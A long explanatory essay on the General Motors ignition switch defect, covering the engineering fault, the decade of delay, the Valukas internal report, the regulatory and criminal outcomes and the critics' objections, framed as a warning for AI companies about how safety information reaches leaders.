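# The General Motors ignition switch scandal and the Valukas report as a warning for AI companies

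## The faulty switch, the ten-year delay and the recall

In 2002, General Motors (GM) began selling a group of cheap cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, stall the engine and disable the airbags. Drivers complained almost at once and the first deaths came in 2004, but GM did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. The company then hired Anton Valukas, of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why it had taken so long. His report to GM's board in May 2014 attributed the delay to a culture of inaction and found no conspiracy, but federal prosecutors charged GM in 2015 with concealing the defect. How, and whether, knowledge of a danger gets from engineers to executives, regulators and the public is also an open question at the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

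GM and federal prosecutors agree on most of the engineering. GM accepted as true the long Statement of Facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, and Valukas gives much the same account up to 2012.

### How the switch failed

An ignition switch has several positions, including Off, Accessory and Run. In Run, a spring pushes a small pin, the detent plunger, into a notch inside the switch. To turn the key, the driver must force the plunger out of the notch. Engineers measure the twist this takes in newton-centimetres (N-cm). One N-cm is roughly the twist produced by a 100-gram weight hanging one centimetre from the axis. The plunger and spring supply nearly all the resistance. Two GM engineers, Fedullo and Seyam (2014), removed both parts and measured 1.3 N-cm from friction alone, as they report in *Robustness to unintended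 ignition key rotation with key ring only*.

GM specified a torque of 20 N-cm, plus or minus 5, for turning the switch, so the minimum was 15. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported torque as low as 9.5 N-cm, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014). McSwain Engineering (2014), working for a plaintiff, later measured 9.24 N-cm for a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt switch and 17.57 for a new replacement.

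In June 2005, two GM safety executives test-drove a Cobalt and found that brushing the key with a knee easily shut the car off. A heavy key ring could also shut it off when the road jolted the car. The head of the key had a slot instead of a safer round hole, so the ring could slide to one end and pull off-centre, with a lever arm that Fedullo and Seyam put at 0.95 cm. By their formula, twenty house keys hanging still exert only about 1.5 N-cm of torque, so a jolt would have to multiply that about sixfold to turn even a defective switch. On GM's test track, potholes and rough surfaces turned the key when the ring was heavy enough. The key never turned with 0.3 pounds (about 135 grams) or less on it, nor in more than 80 repeat runs with a bare key or an empty ring. These track tests covered road shock but not contact with a knee.

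When the key slips to Accessory in a moving car, the engine cuts out and the driver loses power steering and power brakes, which is called a moving stall. The sensing diagnostic module, the computer that controls airbag deployment, also shuts down, so the airbags don't deploy if the car then crashes. *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), an internal General Motors slide deck, reviews crashes in which the car had typically left the road or clipped something small shortly before the main impact. This timing made the fault deadly, because the jolt that moved the key came just before the crash in which the driver needed the airbag.

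Crash data support this for many of the cases GM suspected, but not all. Of the 23 reported airbag non-deployments in the deck, the module had recorded Accessory in 13, Run in eight, Off in one and nothing in one. The Saturn Ion, the first car with the switch, had a module that could not record anything after losing power, so Ion crashes left no such record.

### Approval, complaints and the rejected key

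GM began developing the switch in the late 1990s because it wanted a cheaper, more reliable part that several models could share. The title of the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014) suggests that it also wanted the key to turn more smoothly. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, settled on the 15 N-cm minimum in March 2001. The prototype then repeatedly scored "Not OK" in tests by Delphi, the supplier. In early 2002, Delphi warned DeGiorgio that a stiffer detent could wear out or crack other components, raise costs and cause delay. He told Delphi to "maintain present course" and described himself as "tired of the switch from hell". GM put the switch into the Ion in 2002 and the Cobalt in 2004.

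Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told senators that a single engineer had approved the substandard part and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not know of it until 2013. The investigators' ignorance matters more than the engineer's approval, because they did not need a confession from the engineer, DeGiorgio, to suspect the switch. A GM pre-production report of July 2001 had already noted its "low detent plunger force", and stalls soon gave them plenty of reason to measure it.

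In 2004 GM engineers found that a Cobalt repeatedly stalled when the driver grazed the key. One of them asked DeGiorgio whether the switch met its torque specification and got no reply, according to Fortune's (2014) account of the Valukas report. Staff also closed an October 2004 problem report about low key effort with a code meaning that the part met requirements, according to the chronology in GM's slide deck, but the part did not meet them.

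GM opened a formal inquiry into possible fixes in November 2004 and closed it in March 2005 without acting. Its engineers had classed stalling while moving as a matter of customer convenience. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that they reasoned a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road. Because of that classification, a fix had to be justified on cost, whereas a safety defect has to be fixed whatever it costs. The engineers found that none of the proposed fixes made "an acceptable business case".

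One manager on the Cobalt disagreed. He thought that suddenly losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it regardless of cost. He was not thinking of the airbags. Everyone in the discussion already had the facts he used to challenge the convenience label, so the engineers' failure to see the airbag connection is only part of the explanation.

A simple remedy was to replace the slot in the key with a hole, which would hold the ring near the centre and shorten the lever. It cost less than a dollar a car. After a second inquiry opened in May 2005, engineers agreed to make the change for the 2007 Cobalt, then dropped it, and GM adopted it only for the 2010 model year. The engineers were right that the hole was not a complete fix, since a driver's knee could still have knocked the key out of position, but GM later admitted that it would have significantly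 reduced unexpected shutoffs. General Motors' *GMX001 Lock Module Detent in RUN* (2014) describes a different proposal, to add a second detent for 57 cents a car plus tooling. The "57 cents" cited in the 2014 congressional hearings probably came from that slide. By late 2013 GM estimated that it would cost $14.2 million to put inserts in the keys of about 710,000 cars, or about $20 each, and $37.7 million to replace their switches.

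*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to consumers, on 28 February 2005. The notice identified the ignition switch's low torque, mentioned that the car could stall and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. In June, GM publicly acknowledged that a driver could knock the key out of Run, but told a newspaper that it did not regard this as a safety issue. Late that year, GM issued a bulletin offering customers who complained an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. About 430 people received one between 2005 and 2014.

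### The same part number and the Melton lawsuit

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new switch with a longer plunger and a different spring. He kept the old part number, against normal GM practice, so the parts records did not show the change and nobody could tell a good switch from a defective one without taking it apart. An engineer noted the higher torque during another Ion inquiry in March 2007, but the note did not reach the people who later needed it.

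By then outsiders had found the link to the airbags. Two teenagers died in Wisconsin in October 2006 when a 2005 Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not deploy. A police officer who examined the car wrote in February 2007 that the switch seemed to have been in the Accessory position, "preventing the airbags from deploying". Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April and cited GM's dealer bulletin. GM assigned an engineer to track such crashes that year, but did not put an investigator on the problem until August 2011.

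In May 2012 GM staff measured the ignition switches of 44 cars at a salvage yard. Most of the switches from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below specification, while later ones met it. The investigators could not explain the difference because every year's switch had the same part number, and DeGiorgio told them he knew of no relevant change. GM spent much of the next year and a half looking for the explanation, and this delay became the centre of the criminal case.

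A lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton revealed that older and newer switches differed. Melton, aged 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed with its switch in Accessory. Nine days earlier GM had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power-steering fault, accepting that loss of power steering was by itself a safety defect. That is hard to reconcile with calling a moving stall, which also cuts power steering, an inconvenience. An expert for the Melton family dismantled and compared an old switch and a newer one. McSwain Engineering's exhibits show a plunger 3.68 mm high in a 2005 switch and 5.08 mm high in a 2008 one. On 29 April 2013 the family's lawyer showed DeGiorgio x-rays of two such switches under oath. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference, but the next day he took two switches apart himself and saw it.

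GM's outside expert confirmed the finding by July, and GM settled with the family for $5 million at the end of August. In October Delphi supplied the paperwork showing that DeGiorgio had ordered the change.

### The five-day rule and the recalls

Carmakers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must by law notify the agency, owners and dealers. It has five working days from that decision. The definition of safety covers unreasonable risk both of accidents and of death or injury in an accident, so stalling while driving and an airbag that fails to deploy could each qualify as a safety defect.

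This rule is weak because the deadline for reporting a defect starts only when the company itself judges that the defect affects safety. While GM called the stalls a convenience matter, in its own view it had nothing to report. GM's internal rules also allowed only a committee of three vice-presidents to declare a safety defect, so an engineer or a lawyer could be quite sure of the danger before the company had formally decided anything.

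NHTSA had some warning of the problem. In 2007 it asked GM about the high number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions. The *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, counts 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself reported to the agency on the recalled cars through 2013. But these were claims of every kind, and they could not show NHTSA the torque of a switch or the history of a part number, both of which GM had.

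GM notified NHTSA on 7 February 2014 of a defect in 619,122 Cobalts and Pontiac G5s. On 25 February it added 748,024 other cars, including the Ion. A third notice on 28 March covered 823,788 newer cars, because repair shops might have fitted them with old switches. The three notices brought the recall to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States and about 2.6 million worldwide. In May GM admitted failing to report the defect within the required five days and paid a fine of $35 million, the legal maximum, or about $16 for each car recalled in the United States.

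### Counting the deaths

GM first acknowledged 13 deaths, and had raised the count to 15 by September 2015. It counted only people who died in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to the failure of a frontal airbag. This excludes back-seat passengers, whom a frontal airbag would not have protected, and anyone who died because the car stalled while moving and became hard to control. Brooke Melton's family blamed the loss of power steering and made no claim about the frontal airbag, so her death falls outside the definition even though her case exposed the defect. GM's figure is best read as a minimum for deaths involving frontal airbag failure.

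Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, also ran GM's fund and accepted claims for 124 deaths. The Senate Commerce Committee printed his rules in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). The defective switch had to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury, the ordinary legal standard. Claimants could use the car itself, its recorded data, police reports, photographs, witness statements or repair records as evidence. Feinberg rejected any claim where an airbag had fired, since that meant the car still had power. He accepted claims for passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and he ignored any negligence by the driver.

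In practice the test was looser than its name suggests. According to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015), the staff made no rigorous engineering finding on whether the defect had "caused" a particular death, because that would have slowed the process. Of the 124 accepted deaths, 92 involved evidence of speeding, drink or drugs, a missing seat belt or similar. An airbag might still have saved some of those people, but nobody established how many. The count could also be too low. The fund turned down 349 of 473 death claims, and a family whose wrecked car had been scrapped years earlier might have had little evidence left. The count also excludes deaths for which families sued instead or never filed a claim.

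Fortune (2015) observed that Feinberg's total was nearly ten times GM's original one. The comparison fairly shows how little GM's first number covered, but it does not mean that GM had hidden 111 deaths it knew about, because the two counts used different criteria. Other estimates are even rougher. Some members of Congress put the toll near 100 in mid-2014, and Reuters arrived at 74, a total GM disputed, by searching federal crash records for accidents that resembled the known cases. Such a search can show that a car has a suspicious record, but not where the key was in any one crash.

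The fund's figures are more informative about the delay than about the exact toll. Of the 399 death and injury claims it accepted, 271 were for accidents on or after 10 July 2009, more than two years after the police report in Wisconsin.

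## What the Valukas report found: silence without a conspiracy

GM hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, in March 2014. The board wanted an "unvarnished" account of the delay and recommendations for preventing a repeat. Valukas left it to government officials and the courts to decide whether anyone had broken the law.

In about 70 days, Valukas's firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses, some for six to eight hours, and collected more than 41 million documents, including the hard drives of top executives. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that his team had checked employees' claims against the documents and other witnesses' accounts. He got much less from outside GM. At a House hearing in June 2014, he testified that he could not interview staff at Delphi, the switch's supplier, and that none of the crash victims' lawyers he wrote to had replied (House Energy and Commerce Committee,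 *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). The Center for Auto Safety called his report a whitewash, but most of the habits he documented would be dangerous whatever the motives behind them.

### How a safety question became a cost question

According to Valukas, GM's engineers labeled stalling a convenience issue mainly because they did not know that a stall disabled the airbags. GM had designed the airbags to stay off in most circumstances when the key was in Accessory or Off, so that they would not injure people in a parked car, as Weinstein and Wild explain in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*. The people investigating the stalls did not understand this feature.

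The label meant that any fix had to be worth its cost, and GM's Product Investigations group, whose job was to find safety defects, did not challenge the label. The group opened an inquiry in 2005 and closed it within a month. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce the problem drivers had complained about by driving around a company parking lot, a poor test of what would happen on a rough road at speed.

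GM's regulator had also given it reason to doubt the label. In May 2004 GM invited NHTSA to its test track to show that a driver could still control a stalled car. NHTSA replied in June that being able to control the car would not necessarily excuse a manufacturer from a recall if the number of failures was very high, according to *General Motors* (Wanasika and Conner, 2018), a teaching case that draws heavily on Valukas.

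At least one employee saw the danger without needing to know about airbags. In October 2005 she was driving a 2006 Chevrolet Impala home from work at 45 miles per hour when she hit a pothole and the car shut off, forcing another car to swerve around her. She wrote to colleagues that this was "a serious safety problem", suggested a switch with a stronger detent and said she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the Impala in June 2014.

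The label also shaped what executives heard. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a former chief executive learned of the stalls in 2009 from a presentation about reducing warranty costs. The presentation did not mention crashes, deaths or airbags.

### Committees, nods and salutes

GM had a committee, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, that was meant to catch the kind of connection its engineers missed. It brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice when a fault in one system affected another. According to the Valukas report, the committee received a presentation on 1 March 2005 that listed two "Best Solutions" to the stalling problem, neither of which improved the switch itself. The committee also rejected a proposal to change the switch, and nobody on it mentioned the airbags.

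Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from an association of former federal prosecutors. He could not work out who had made the decisions. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal research, observes that GM's procedures looked conscientious on paper, but that with several committees dealing with parts of the same problem, no person or team had to make sure anything happened. The arrangement also let individuals feel they had done their duty once they had told a committee.

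GM's employees had names for the resulting behaviour. One witness described the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point outwards at others to show that the responsibility is someone else's. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out. Engineers agreed to replace the slot in the Cobalt's key with a hole and then dropped the plan, which looks much like a GM nod. But both terms describe general habits, so they are better evidence of how GM's staff saw their company than of why any one decision failed.

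The habit was probably old. Wanasika and Conner quote Ross Perot, a former GM director, complaining in 1988 that when someone at GM saw a snake, the company hired a consultant on snakes, formed a committee on snakes and discussed it for a couple of years. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that a senior GM lawyer asked a vice-president to act as "champion" of the airbag inquiry, though an inquiry into fatal crashes should not have needed one.

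Even the three vice-presidents on the committee with the power to order a recall decided in December 2013 to wait about six weeks for more information. Weinstein and Wild report that presentations to the committee left out the number of deaths, so its members could not tell how urgent the matter was.

### Missing notes and forbidden words

GM's staff were reluctant to take notes at safety meetings, which made it easier to make empty promises. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, discuss this habit under the heading "Don't Take Notes" and describe an older case that shows why people at GM might have feared written records. In a 1973 memo, GM engineer Edward Ivey valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that GM would never want opposing lawyers to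 identify Ivey. Both documents came out in court, and in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later reduced the award.

By 2008 GM was training engineers in how to write. NHTSA attached slides from one session that January to its 2014 settlement with the company. In the slides, GM told staff to imagine their words in a newspaper and listed "judgment words" to avoid. The list included lurid terms such as "deathtrap", "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also ordinary engineering safety terms such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "safety" itself. GM suggested replacing "safety" with "has potential safety implications" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

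Some of this was good advice. "Broke and separated 10 mm" is more informative to an investigator than "failed", and the slides also told engineers to make sure they addressed any risk they identified. But the slides discouraged engineers from adding a conclusion to a measurement. They listed "Dangerous... almost caused accident" among the comments that supposedly did not help solve problems. The woman who reported the Impala had used three of the listed words in the phrase "serious safety problem". A rule against calling a defect a safety matter in writing also made GM less likely to reach the judgment that started its five-day deadline for notifying NHTSA.

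GM was already choosing its words carefully before this training. Its February 2005 notice to dealers mentioned stalling, and so did a draft service bulletin on the switch later that year. GM's product investigators removed the word before the bulletin went to dealers and NHTSA in December. The quality manager who wrote the draft told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might raise a safety concern and suggest that GM should recall the car. Others confirmed that it might attract NHTSA's attention. The published bulletin still disclosed the basic fault, that low torque could let a driver turn off the ignition by accident, but it left out the word most likely to make a regulator see the fault as dangerous. Ignorance alone can hardly explain this, since the people avoiding the word understood what it would imply.

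### The police report in GM's files

Keith Young, the state trooper who linked the switch to the airbags after the 2006 Wisconsin crash, had no access to GM's engineering data. He searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts whose ignition had switched off while the car was being driven. In three of the complaints, the driver's leg or knee had touched the key or key chain.

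GM received Young's report and stored it in its electronic legal files. An employee also sent it to NHTSA in a routine quarterly submission, and the agency overlooked it too. According to CNNMoney, GM's lawyers and engineers working on the airbag cases learned of the report only in 2014, seven years after Young wrote it.

GM's executives did not learn of the Indiana University study, which NHTSA had commissioned, until a plaintiff's expert produced it in 2012. Valukas credits the university's researchers with also making the connection, but Wanasika and Conner, citing a later NHTSA review, describe them as more cautious than Young. According to that review, the researchers found the key in Accessory but said it was "not known" whether that explained the airbags' failure to deploy. The trooper's report is therefore the stronger example of what GM missed.

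GM's investigators might have searched harder if they had known how many people had died. When the Product Investigations group took on the airbag problem in 2011, it did not ask for figures on deaths and injuries, and nobody supplied them. In September 2012, another team of GM investigators asked to examine a crashed Cobalt, but colleagues replied that the company had quarantined the cars because of pending lawsuits.

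### What the lawyers did with the claims

GM's lawyers saw the crashes mainly as claims to value and settle. Committees that included both safety lawyers and product liability lawyers decided which cases to settle. *A Failure to Start*, an article in the in-house lawyers' magazine ACC Docket, reports that some members thought they should also look for trends that might point to a safety problem, but others did not.

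In October 2010 an outside law firm warned GM that it might have to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, over the Cobalt's airbags. GM received another such warning in 2012. In July of that year Nabeel Peracha, a newly hired GM lawyer, asked why the company had not recalled the car. The answer was that the engineers did not know how to fix the problem and there had been few incidents. Neither was a good reason to leave owners uninformed, since GM could have warned them to remove everything from their key rings while it looked for a repair.

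None of this reached Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel. According to Michigan Public (2014), Barra defended him before senators by saying that he "had a system in place" but that the matter "wasn't brought to his attention". This was a weak defence, because the system had failed to bring him repeated warnings of punitive damages over fatal crashes.

ACC Docket argues that Valukas judged the lawyers too harshly, because patterns look obvious to someone who already knows the answer. It gives a hypothetical example in which yearly claims about one part rise from three to 12, and points out that a company with thousands of parts would see some such increases by chance. Valukas offered no statistical test to show that the Cobalt claims stood out. This is a reasonable defence for the early years, when the lawyers had a handful of unexplained crashes. It is much weaker after October 2010, because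 outside counsel had by then spelled out the danger and the lawyers no longer needed to detect a trend. The article accepts that junior lawyers were reluctant to raise concerns, and suggests that Valukas may have been too lenient towards their superiors.

Valukas reviewed the legal department's emails and interviewed GM's outside lawyers, and found no evidence that GM had settled any case to hide the defect or avoid a recall. But even without that intent, settling a case could delay the discovery of the defect because it ended the plaintiff's own investigation. Such an investigation exposed the changed switch in the Melton case.

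### How the danger stayed below senior management

GM's leaders could remain unaware of the danger without anyone ordering silence. An engineer who considered stalling a nuisance had no reason to tell a vice-president about it, and a committee member could assume that another committee was dealing with it. A lawyer who had settled a claim could close the file. Each of them might leave out a little of what they knew, or describe it in milder words, without thinking they were hiding anything.

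Barra testified that she had heard nothing about the problem from two people who might have told her. Gay Kent, the director of vehicle safety, had taken part in GM's 2004 decisions about stalling. Jim Federico was assigned to the airbag problem in 2012 and reported to Barra for part of the time he worked on it. Barra said she learned in December 2013 that GM was studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on 31 January 2014 that it involved the ignition switch. Valukas agreed that GM's senior leaders had been unaware of the danger for years.

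Fear also kept some people quiet. Steven Oakley, a GM employee, told Valukas that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced out his predecessor, Courtland Kelley, for doing so. Other staff worried about delaying a new car, and a few mentioned retaliation. At the House hearing, Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, argued that the executives' ignorance was itself alarming, because it was their job to build a company in which such news reached them. Barra's description of the GM nod supports this criticism, because it shows she knew that people at GM agreed to plans and did not carry them out, even if she didn't know about the switch.

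### Why Valukas found no trade of safety for cost

Valukas found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost, as Barra (2014) told her staff in *GM CEO Mary Barra's Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*. Engineers had repeatedly rejected repairs because of their price, but Valukas reasoned that people can knowingly make this trade only if they believe safety is at stake. The engineers debated cost because they thought the problem was an inconvenience.

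At the House hearing, Valukas agreed that it would be a cover-up if an employee understood that information concerned safety and deliberately hid it. He said he had found nobody who had done this with the Cobalt.

This reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on what employees believed, and they had good reason to present their beliefs as innocent. Valukas could check their accounts against emails and other records, but people who avoid writing down that something is dangerous leave few records of having thought so. GM's staff had also heard from the company both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue and that "cost is everything". An engineer could obey both messages by not calling a problem a safety issue.

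The convenience label also explains only part of the delay. Valukas testified that employees saw the stalls as a convenience matter until about 2009. He told the Senate that by 2011 they knew about a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be responsible. GM still didn't recall the cars until 2014. Valukas blamed the later delay on a lack of urgency and on DeGiorgio's false statement that he had never changed the switch. He may be right, but moving slowly on a suspected fatal defect is a different failing from not recognising the danger.

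### Dismissals, reforms and their results

When GM released the report in June 2014, Barra announced that 15 people had left the company and that GM had disciplined five others. She said some had left because of misconduct or incompetence and others because they had not done enough. Those who left included a vice-president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer.

GM also appointed a vice-president for global vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and gave recall decisions to more senior managers. A new programme, Speak Up for Safety, encouraged employees to report dangers and promised to recognise those who did. Barra told staff to contact her directly if their supervisors did not deal with a problem properly. She also accepted Valukas's recommendation that GM should never close a report of a safety problem just because a fix lacked a business case.

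GM's settlement with NHTSA required the company to enforce its policy against retaliation and disavow the training that had discouraged words such as "safety". GM could also no longer postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found a defect's exact cause or a way to repair it, which had been one of the main excuses for delay. These three duties had no end date, although most of the settlement lasted only three years.

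The clearest early sign of change was GM's treatment of stalling. On 16 June 2014 it recalled more than three million cars, including the Impala, because their keys could slip out of Run, although it knew of no deaths from the fault. By then it had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles worldwide. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July, one senator called the record number of recalls "a good sign". The recalls did show that GM now treated a stall as a safety matter. But Congress and prosecutors were watching the company closely, and many of the recalls dealt with old faults, so they do not show how GM would handle a new problem once the attention had faded.

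There is less evidence about whether employees became more willing to speak up. Barra told the House hearing that Oakley was still at GM and had since raised safety concerns, which the company was investigating. But DeGette said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals had made people more afraid of losing their jobs. Both were early, second-hand reports. GM's later code of conduct, *We Speak Up!*, offers staff several ways to report a danger, including a telephone line run by an outside company. But employees had reported the stalls many times before 2014, and the company failed to handle those reports properly. Better evidence would be how long GM now takes to get from a first report to a recall, and what happens to the careers of the people who make such reports.

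## The case that GM concealed the defect

The criminal case against GM covers only the end of the ten-year delay, from spring 2012 to February 2014. Prosecutors alleged that by the start of that period some GM engineers, supervisors and lawyers knew the defective switch could disable the airbags. They said the company kept this from NHTSA for about 20 months while it prepared a recall at its own pace. GM accepted the underlying facts.

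### From the salvage yard to the recall

By early 2011 some of GM's lawyers had noticed that several Cobalt crashes involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch. In July they took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the Product Investigations group. The manager who ran the group day to day wrote before the meeting that the problem was "ugly". He assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012, according to the Statement of Facts that GM agreed to with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

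At the end of that month a group of GM engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales used to weigh fish, and measured the force needed to turn the key in several cars. An electrical engineer then found the old customer complaints and the 2005 service bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch was probably the reason the airbags had failed. His boss told the manager of Product Investigations and the GM lawyer who advised on recalls.

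Better measurements in May confirmed the finding. GM still could not explain why newer cars had stronger switches, because DeGiorgio had changed the part without changing its number, but it knew that a specific group of older cars was dangerous. An executive who oversaw the next year's meetings later said they were meant to choose the best remedy and set the exact scope of the recall, since the cause was already known. Some staff wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts and a complete explanation before they told NHTSA anything. It was sensible to want these before a recall, but none of them justified failing to warn the drivers of the older cars.

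Normally, Product Investigations took a suspected safety problem to a weekly review, which could refer it to the committees that decided on recalls. The group had done this promptly with the switch in 2005, when it thought the stalls were a nuisance. In 2012, when it knew about the deaths, it kept the matter "offline", outside the recall process, until 5 November 2013.

Meanwhile GM was describing that process to NHTSA. In October 2012 its staff gave officials the impression that GM handled every safety problem promptly and in the same orderly way. In July 2013 GM's outside lawyers warned that the Melton family's lawyer could make a compelling case that GM had known of the defect for nine years and done essentially nothing. The next day NHTSA's head of defect investigations complained by email that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act", including on airbags. On 7 November GM staff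 showed NHTSA a chart in which the average problem took 13 days to go from the start of the recall process to a decision. They did not mention the ignition switch, which had entered the process two days before and would take 87 days.

The decision slipped from November to December and then to the end of January. In December the director in charge of the recall process wrote that the "absolute last thing" GM needed was to rush a decision and then have no repair to offer. By then everyone involved knew a recall was inevitable, and some, including GM's safety director, were worried about how the timeline would look to NHTSA.

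People were still driving and buying the cars. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees. The ignition switch was in Accessory, and the airbag did not deploy. Between spring 2012 and spring 2013, GM's dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch. GM had certified these cars as safe, and the certificate specifically covered the ignition system and keys.

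### The charges and how the case ended

In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal material facts from a regulator and with wire fraud. The fraud charge rested largely on the online assurances about used cars. Prosecutors could not charge GM simply for missing the five-day deadline, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for that. The U.S. attorney, Preet Bharara, told reporters that his office had to apply the laws "as we find them", according to Courthouse News.

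GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement instead of pleading guilty. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps to agreed terms. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose "a potentially lethal safety defect" and had misled consumers. It forfeited $900 million, which it could not deduct from its taxes, and promised not to publicly contradict the agreement's Statement of Facts.

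GM also accepted an independent monitor for three years. *United States v. General Motors Company*, a notice from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, names the monitor as Bart Schwartz, a former federal prosecutor. He reviewed whether GM corrected its past statements about safety, passed what it learned from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, followed its own recall process, and dealt with known defects in certified used cars. He had no power to judge whether any particular recall decision was right. GM's employees could contact him anonymously.

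A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018 at the prosecutors' request (Shepardson, 2018, *U.S. judge dismisses GM ignition switch criminal case*). Prosecutors said GM had complied with all the terms, according to Carscoops.

Bloomberg (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individuals. The duty to report a defect belonged to the company, and no employee could notify NHTSA until three vice-presidents had decided that a defect existed. This probably made it hard to hold any one person responsible for the failure to report. Without individual charges, no court ever ruled on what a particular engineer or lawyer intended.

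Valukas found no deliberate hiding of a safety problem. That finding is hard to reconcile with GM's later admission that its staff kept a known safety defect out of the recall process and gave NHTSA misleading presentations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as hiding. The prosecutors argued that GM concealed a deadly defect by holding it back until the company was ready to present it, though they did not claim that anyone at GM meant to hide it permanently.

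### What critics said Valukas left out

The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to Valukas less than two weeks after GM released his report, accusing him of designing it to avoid a criminal prosecution. Its best evidence came from 19 summary reports that GM sent NHTSA between 2004 and 2007 about deaths in the recalled cars that involved parts likely to be connected with the switch. NHTSA wrote back asking for more information about 17 of them. The Center said these inquiries went to Gay Kent, GM's director of vehicle safety, and that Valukas's report gave no sign that anyone had asked her what she learned from them.

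One inquiry concerned the Wisconsin crash. Valukas wrote that GM had sent NHTSA the state trooper's report in a routine quarterly submission. But the Center said GM sent such documents only in answer to a direct inquiry, and that Kent answered this one on 11 June 2007. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later confirmed that NHTSA received the report that month. If the Center is right, the document linking the switch to the airbags passed through the office of GM's senior safety official seven years before the recall. Valukas should have said whether she read it.

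Senators raised the same gap in July 2014, after the New York Times published some of GM's replies. In one, GM declined to respond, and in others it cited legal privilege or said it had not assessed the cause. Senator Barbara Boxer called this a cover-up, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Valukas first told her that his team had not asked about the matter. He later corrected himself, saying the team had read the death reports, but only for clues to why the recall took so long. His report did not pursue the subject because nobody had accused GM of failing to file the death reports.

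The Center also disputed the idea that GM's leaders saw stalling as harmless. GM's test-track demonstration for NHTSA in May 2004 was part of a disagreement over some sport-utility vehicles that stalled. Nine days later a senior GM committee agreed to recall them for safety reasons, and Valukas did not mention the recall. The omission weakens his account, though the cases were not identical. The fault in the sport-utility vehicles could stop the engine from restarting, whereas a Cobalt driver could turn the key back. NHTSA also accepted at the time that stalls were not always a safety matter.

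Other critics thought the report was too kind to executives. At the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing, Diana DeGette complained that the report held no senior leader responsible. She pointed out that the staff in charge of vehicle safety had reported to Barra, directly or through others, since 2011.

Critics also objected that Jenner & Block had worked for GM for years before the inquiry. The firm's later work strengthened that objection. Valukas and two colleagues signed GM's 2015 agreement with prosecutors as the company's attorneys, so he was now representing GM in a criminal case about whether it had hidden the defect, the same question he had investigated. But the prosecutors credited GM with a "swift and robust" internal investigation and a steady flow of "unvarnished facts" from it. The facts Valukas collected seem to have been more reliable than his conclusion about concealment.

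### Courtland Kelley and his successor

Valukas described silence at GM mostly as a habit. Courtland Kelley's story suggests that managers also taught employees to keep quiet. Bloomberg Businessweek reported his story in June 2014, and the Senate Commerce Committee reprinted the article.

Kelley ran a programme that spot-checked new GM cars at rail yards. In November 2001 he found a Chevrolet TrailBlazer leaking fuel and began pressing for a recall. GM recalled about 60,000 vehicles in April 2002, then moved him to a job overseeing small-car quality, where dealers told him other TrailBlazers were still leaking. In June he wrote to a senior manager that GM was breaking the law, and threatened to go to the authorities if it did nothing within 60 days. About two months later GM added 76,000 vehicles to the recall.

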